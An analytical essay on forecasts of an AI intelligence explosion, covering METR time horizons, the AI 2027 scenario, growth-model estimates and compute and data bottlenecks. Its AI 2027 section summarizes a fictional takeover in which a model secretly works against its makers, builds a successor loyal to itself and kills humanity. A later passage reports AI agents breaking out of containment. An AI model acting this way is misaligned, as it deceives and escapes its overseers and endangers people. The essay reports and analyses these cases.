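Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, compared models with each other instead of with the brain. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) counts orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. When two growth factors multiply, their orders of magnitude simply add, and the sum runs like this:

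1. The computing power that goes into training a leading model grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.
2. Better algorithms get the same result from less computing power, which adds about another half. "Effective compute", the two combined, therefore grows about tenfold a year.
3. Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner compared the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student.
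4. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and so a second leap of similar size.
5. "Unhobbling" comes on top. A plain chatbot can't use a computer or work on a project for days. Removing such handicaps would turn it into something like a remote colleague.

Aschenbrenner concluded that models could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He wrote that accepting this only requires believing in "straight lines on a graph".

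The first two terms are measurable, but unhobbling has no unit, so it can't be added to them. The threshold also depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, which now fits poorly because no student of any age has the same mix of abilities as recent models. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but can't do the work of his video editor.

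The rest of the forecast looks better than many readers expected in 2024. As it predicted, chatbots have become agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. With thirteen months left, 2027 is no longer an outlier among forecasts for automated AI research, although OpenAI still describes people as central to its own AI research.

### What METR measures

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess what abilities it will produce. METR measures what the models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so it indicates how hard the task is. An AI agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than that person.

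METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them. It runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading too much into this figure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also know as little about each project as a new hire would, and an employee who knows the project would often be much quicker.

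From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more and longer tasks, and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of period matters a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the curve from there gives these dates:

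| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. The measurement is least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, because its suite had too few tasks that the newest models failed.

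The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the lengths of the time horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

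### Why a straight line does not predict a break

On a chart whose vertical axis rises by factors of ten, exponential growth is a straight line, and an explosion would be an upward bend. METR looked for one in its data up to March 2025 by fitting a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, but a plain exponential fitted much better. METR also rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown, though the early part of such a curve looks exponential too.

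The shorter doubling times since then could mean the trend is starting to bend upward. Part of the change comes from METR's new mix of tasks, which gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old suite. The remaining acceleration is considerable, but a burst of spending could explain it without any feedback loop.

The trend also reflects years of fast-growing budgets and whatever help AI has already given researchers. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that both will keep growing much as before. Predicting a break requires a separate reason to think that AI will contribute far more after some threshold than it did before.

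No one knows where on this curve the threshold lies, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to find the horizon at which a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI. They concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI might complete year-long projects when given clear instructions but still be unable to decide which projects are worth that much time.

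### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* with others. The detailed scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, bases its argument on a *progress multiplier*, which compares the speed of algorithmic research with what people would manage without AI. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through four milestones.

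| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best engineers at all coding, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than any human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence: far better than people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

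The authors dated the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would take to get from each one to the next, then dividing by the multiplier. Ten years of human work takes less than five months at a multiplier of 25 and about two weeks at 250. The dates in the second half of 2027 therefore depend mostly on the multipliers, which are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

The story splits in October 2027, when a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it for fear of falling behind China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the AIs gain everyone's trust, and in 2030 they kill humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives and brings abundance,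 but a small committee controls it. This is a clear example of a split between possible futures, because the outcome depends on one decision by a handful of people.

A physicist who writes as titotal made the most detailed criticism of the forecast's curve fitting in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In one version of the forecast's model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. Titotal objected that the data gave little support for this curve, and that the curve produces an early date almost regardless of where it starts.

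If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. It grows about a thousandfold in the first 39 months, another thousandfold in the next 14, and a third in less than five. If every doubling took six months, each thousandfold increase would take five years. Because the explosion is built into the curve, getting the threshold wrong by a factor of a thousand may barely change the forecast. Lifland and his co-authors now accept part of the criticism. They acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend should bend, and that the choice can produce vastly different predictions.

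Their dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 their new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. When METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

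### Is reality on its track?

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This figure includes progress from more computing power, so it isn't directly comparable with the multipliers in the table. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027, after they discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold figure.

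The last method deserves some suspicion. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up a chance of less than 4 percent. Keeping only the few runs that predicted it makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, those runs may have been right by accident. The paper reaches no strong conclusions about why the model failed.

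The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the world is far behind the AI 2027 scenario. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own researchers' work, he finds that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, at an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, and the original AI 2027 forecast is more than 100 times too high.

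Differences in the human baseline explain much of the gap with METR. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap, or five to six months of growth at the recent pace. The horizon at OpenAI is also minutes or hours depending on the success rate required. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

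Naam's point about growth is more damaging. Seven doublings can close a hundredfold gap, but he finds that the real-world horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Four months is a short period, but the growth rate of the real-world horizon is the right thing to watch.

The two sides are measuring different things, and both could be right. A company might nearly double its pace with agents that are reliable only on short tasks, if people choose the tasks and catch the failures. But the scenario's next milestones require AI that works without such supervision, and Naam's figures are more direct evidence about that than the speed-up is. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people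 are treating a real possibility as the baseline.

### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Another argument for a near break doesn't rely on a curve. Patel, who called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term in December 2025, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a human-like learner were close, the industry's method of training models on tasks with checkable results would be doomed. That method has since transformed mathematics.

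In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and also describes a run of major results in theoretical computer science.

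Patel's essay of November 13 predates the Riemann proof. Its starting point, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, because it rewards persistence and offers many results that a computer can score. He concludes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away", according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The Long Game quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field".

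The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that Patel skips the hard part. Before a system can improve its score, someone has to define one that measures what they want and that the system can't cheat.

Patel replies that good scores already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is what the first stage of training improves. Others would be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that real advances in learning tend to help across many kinds of tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. He does not think data is a separate obstacle. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better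 data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering and from synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects.

This is a good answer about measuring whether a model has improved, but it is less convincing about choosing what to try, and recent evidence favours Wu. On November 20 METR published a harder set of tests, some of which require judgement, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part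 of AI research and is nearly the same task that Wu said Patel had left out.

Slow feedback is a separate difficulty. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician discusses Copernicus's Sun-centred model of the planets. It made less accurate predictions than the older Earth-centred system because it assumed circular orbits. A scoring rule based on accuracy would have rejected the better idea, and it took others decades to show its worth. Patel concludes that judgement kept such ideas alive, and that nobody can yet write that judgement down as a training signal.

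AI research falls between a proof and the Copernican system in how quickly ideas can be tested. A small experiment may give an answer within hours, but some methods show their benefits only in very large models. The analogy with a proof is therefore strongest for the many small improvements that make existing methods more efficient, and weakest for a change of direction. Even in the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude overtook him.

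Patel has made a similar inference before. In his 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, he recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson correctly predicted that it would be one more benchmark. The new argument is more careful because it requires AI to be good only at AI research. But it still depends on success with clean problems carrying over to AI research, which is messier.

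### Erdil's longer view

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50 percent.

Erdil doubts that better AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, could find many orders of magnitude of improvement before progress stalled, even if it were good at research. He thinks the evidence is too thin to be highly confident that it could. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear soon after research is automated.

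Both guests said the gap between their probabilities was not huge. A one-in-five chance of such an event within about two years is very high by ordinary standards, and they agreed that it calls for a serious plan. Erdil has also changed his view considerably since 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was about three decades off.

### The record of earlier forecasts

AI enthusiasts have made wrong predictions since the field began. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Amodei says this came true at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judges the prediction clearly wrong for programming as a whole.

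Lately, though, the larger surprises have come from progress that was faster than predicted. In October 2026 Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, but Alpöge and Claude had one the following month. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. People who expect rapid change underestimated it too. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that range.

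The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks sceptics should now stand by the tests they set. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago his most cautious colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems. Both have happened, and he objects to people who respond by naming a new test each time. He is right that anyone who set those conditions should revise their view, but how much depends on why they chose them. Someone who thought such mathematics required general intelligence has learned that it doesn't, so the result is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it once seemed.

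In these few cases, forecasters predicted progress too late on problems with a definite answer and too early in work spread across a whole profession. That would support short timelines for the parts of AI research whose results can be checked, and longer ones for the rest. But a handful of well-remembered predictions is not a fair sample, and most of those who were wrong about mathematics had no obvious way of knowing it a month before the results came.

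Some current forecasts can soon be checked. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

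## Would the loop speed up or fade? The mathematics and the estimates

Forecasts of a break in 2027 or 2028 generally assume that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research. This will happen only if the supply of AI research grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists have long used growth models to make this comparison in industries such as farming and computer chips, and several groups have recently applied the same equations to AI.

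### The growth model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, scaled so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In the standard model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones's work in 1995,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L* / *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder. If β is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as many researchers to improve at the same percentage rate.

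As long as people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips do more research. The outcome depends on *r* = 1/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

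If the first doubling takes a time *T*, three values of *r* give very different futures:

| Growth in software | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *T* | *T* | *T* |
| 4-fold | 3*T* | 2*T* | 1.7*T* |
| 32-fold | 31*T* | 5*T* | 2.8*T* |
| 1,024-fold | 1,023*T* | 10*T* | 3.3*T* |

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so any number of doublings fits within about 3.4*T*. With *r* = 1, growth is a steady exponential. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades.

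Improvements get harder to find in all three columns, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate in calendar time. The loop fades only if each doubling of software takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

Even a loop that fades could bring rapid progress at first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about thirty times better in under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

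The simple model makes the strong assumptions that AI has replaced every human researcher, including the ones who decide what to work on, and that doubling the labour doubles the pace of improvement, as if nobody ever duplicated anyone else's work. It also assumes that nobody waits for a training run to finish, so it ignores the length of each round, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as pivotal. It keeps *r* constant, although *r* must eventually fall to zero as progress reaches the physical limits of a given stock of chips. Only the assumption of fixed hardware clearly makes the model underestimate the speed of progress, since AI companies will presumably go on buying chips.

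### Estimating *r*

Nobody can observe an automated loop yet, so researchers estimate *r* from research done by people. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. The computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months, and the central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

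Eth and Davidson thought the true figure for AI was higher, perhaps 1 to 4, because these estimates mostly leave out improvements that make a model more capable rather than cheaper. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. All of Epoch's data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so the calculation may attribute to researchers some progress that came from the extra computing power.

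Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden worked through these adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45 percent for gains made after the main training run | 4 |
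| Lowered because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lowered because there are no new, larger scales of hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Lowered because researchers will have used up more of the easy ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

The starting point is a measurement, but most of the adjustments rest on judgement, and small changes can reverse the result. Without the 45 percent increase in the third row, *r* would be about 0.8 and the loop would fade. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. A factor of 1.7 would leave *r* almost exactly at 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that the loop accelerates at about 60 percent.

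The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas get harder to find even when *r* is 2.

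Computer chips illustrate the difference. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, made the idea famous and is the source of the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. But Davidson has estimated that *r* for computing hardware was about 7, meaning that the cost of computing halved seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Eth and Davidson suspect that this is an overestimate, but it is far above 1. Hardware progress did not become explosive, since chips were not doing the research.

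Some economists dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) report in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that patents per unit of research spending have been rising, but that firms' average growth after controlling for patents has declined. This gives only limited support to predictions of an explosion, because a self-improvement loop needs large gains in efficiency, which a growing number of minor ideas might not supply.

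### How large the burst could be

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, with a range of 2 to 32, because the systems get in one another's way and share a fixed amount of computing power.

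The eightfold jump matters more to their results than the feedback loop. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Software progress alone, at eight times its usual pace, would produce four years' worth of ordinary AI progress in one year, even if *r* were exactly 1. Their simulations give about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

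The loop is also weaker in their full equation. Each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* measures how much faster research goes when more AI systems work in parallel. With their median values of 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, each doubling is only 3 or 4 percent shorter than the last, so after ten doublings the pace has risen by less than half. They assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits, and at these values it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. The typical case is therefore a sudden jump to a much faster pace that then changes slowly. An explosion in the mathematical sense requires a considerably higher *r*.

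How long the burst lasts depends on how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden put this at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They assume that training the first AI able to automate the research takes about 10²⁸ operations. A person's lifetime of learning is thought to take about 10²⁴, which leaves four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people. The rest comes from guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain, for example by learning from better material. Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, which is only three or four doublings. If they are right, the value of *r* hardly matters.

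The burst could also end early because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total computing power needed falls by almost half, and further progress then depends entirely on the other process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, since AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

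### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop as it is now, without assuming that AI has replaced the researchers. They break it into three links: how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much algorithms improve when research effort rises. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power.

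They set the last of these links at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the first link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. To sustain the loop, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

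Their evidence on the remaining link comes from Anthropic. When the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude models have gained about 16 points since then, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop falls short. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

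The gap between 9 and 15 makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. The same paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true rate is tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop already passes it. If engineers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI companies have better data, and the economists list the figures that the companies could publish without revealing much.

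In September 2026, Naam estimated more pessimistically that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step. One of his main pieces of evidence is how much useful research companies get from additional AI activity. In a recap the following month, he noted that, per researcher, OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) but had run only 1.6 times as many experiments.

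That input can strongly affect the answer, as a rough calculation shows. Going from 1 to 124 takes about seven doublings, and each doubling of AI activity brought only about 7 percent more experiments, an elasticity of about 0.1. If the rest of the loop had a combined strength of 1, this link would make the whole loop ten times too weak. If the rest had a strength of 2, the loop would still be five times too weak. Naam's other inputs are the steep diminishing returns to training models for longer and to giving them more time to think.

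Advocates can reasonably object that the number of experiments is a poor measure of research. Agents may use tokens to find bugs, plan better experiments or analyse results, which could make each experiment more valuable. Chips also limit how many experiments a company can run, and OpenAI's supply grew far less than 124-fold. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also suggests that AI contributes more than a count of experiments would show. But if a shortage of chips held down the number of experiments, that points to the most serious objection to a software explosion.

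### The compute bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and 20 of them are spent waiting for experiments that cannot run any faster. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the other 80 hours shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the project would still need 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument applied to AI research, and it matters because experiments use so much computing power. According to one estimate, they used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

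The example assumes that nobody can reorganise the work to reduce waiting. With plenty of AI researchers, a company might plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally to begin with, and that labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, research output roughly doubles, which is the most it can rise however much labour is added. At 1, it rises tenfold, and at 2, about thirtyfold. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1, which lets output grow without limit as labour increases.

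In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative prices changed. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, labour and compute are substitutes, so a software explosion could happen despite the shortage of chips. In the second, they are complements, so the shortage would stop it.

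The two versions differ in how they count compute. The first counts the total amount available for research. The second counts it relative to the size of the leading models, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. Companies' computing budgets grew enormously over the decade, but so did their models, so the number of near-full-size experiments they could run grew far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, with Cunningham and others, calls the findings inconclusive.

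Much therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Eth and Davidson think they often will. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers told the AI 2027 team that with a tenth of their compute, they would expect to make progress only 40 percent more slowly.

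Other evidence suggests the loop could fade. Cunningham and colleagues cite work in which Hans Gundlach and others found faster algorithmic progress in the largest models, at about 2.5 times a year, than in small ones, at about 1.5 times. If the best new techniques work only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of things to improve. But the difference could also arise because companies expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for techniques that work without them. Nobody knows what a serious search would find.

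An experiment could tell us more than further analysis of old data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that experts disagree so much because the evidence is so weak. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

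Advocates also reply that the stock of chips need not stay fixed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for many more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, add that AI could also speed up innovation outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this model in which the strengths of the different loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade by itself, but economic loops worth another 0.5 would bring the total above 1.

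This is a good reason to expect an explosion even if software alone cannot produce one. But an explosion that depends on new chips would be slower than the one claimed for software, and more likely to take years than months, because companies must build factories and power stations before they can run more chips. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

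### The data bottleneck

AI researchers might also run short of training data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and Patel and Han found much the same. Some of that progress came from filtering data, which is probably a one-time gain. If future gains require new data about the world, better algorithms alone can't produce them.

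Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' two-stage answer. First, AI produces its own training material for mathematics and code by writing many problems and keeping those with verified answers. It can also practise in virtual environments, much as AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. Second, the automated researchers invent a learning method that needs as few examples as people do, so a little human data would be enough for almost any subject.

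The first stage is already happening, but the second needs a breakthrough and, according to Transformer, will probably require new paradigms. Noahpinion reports that Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than people have now. That could make up for inefficient learning wherever a computer can simulate the task and score the result, but many tasks don't allow this.

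The self-improvement loop may not need those other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve faster while broad ones keep improving at their old pace. A shortage of good data about medicine or law would then limit what the resulting AI can do, but it would not stop the loop unless AI research itself depends on skills that AI cannot learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as knowing which lines of research are worth pursuing.

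### How much a million AI researchers would add

In the growth model, better software provides more labour, much of it from copies working in parallel. Naam argued in October 2026 that these copies add much less than modellers assume. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues go further in a 2026 paper, assuming that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

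Naam looks at experiments on groups of AI agents and finds that more agents solve a large number of problems faster, because they can divide them up. But when all the agents work on the same hard problem, the gains from adding more shrink very quickly. The clearest evidence on larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse, so each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds no more than the previous one did. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but Naam points out that this number does not show how much each agent contributed.

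If he is right, the loop must eventually slow down. Suppose each doubling of software also doubles the number of agents, and with logarithmic returns this raises their research output from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4. Suppose also that each doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last. If the first doubling takes one month, the second takes 0.75 months, but the fifth takes a full month again and the seventh takes 1.6. The loop slows because the work needed grows by a fixed percentage, which eventually outgrows any output that rises by fixed steps. Interconnects similarly predicts that adding more agents and compute will lead to more loss and repetition.

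Naam's criticism applies best to the simplest models. Davidson and Houlden already assume that doubling the number of AI systems speeds up software progress by only about 23 percent. They model returns as a power law rather than a logarithm, so their loop can keep accelerating, but the two curves differ only modestly over a few doublings. They also count improvements that make each AI system faster or more capable, whereas Naam's evidence mostly concerns adding copies of the same model. He acknowledges that there is less data than he would like.

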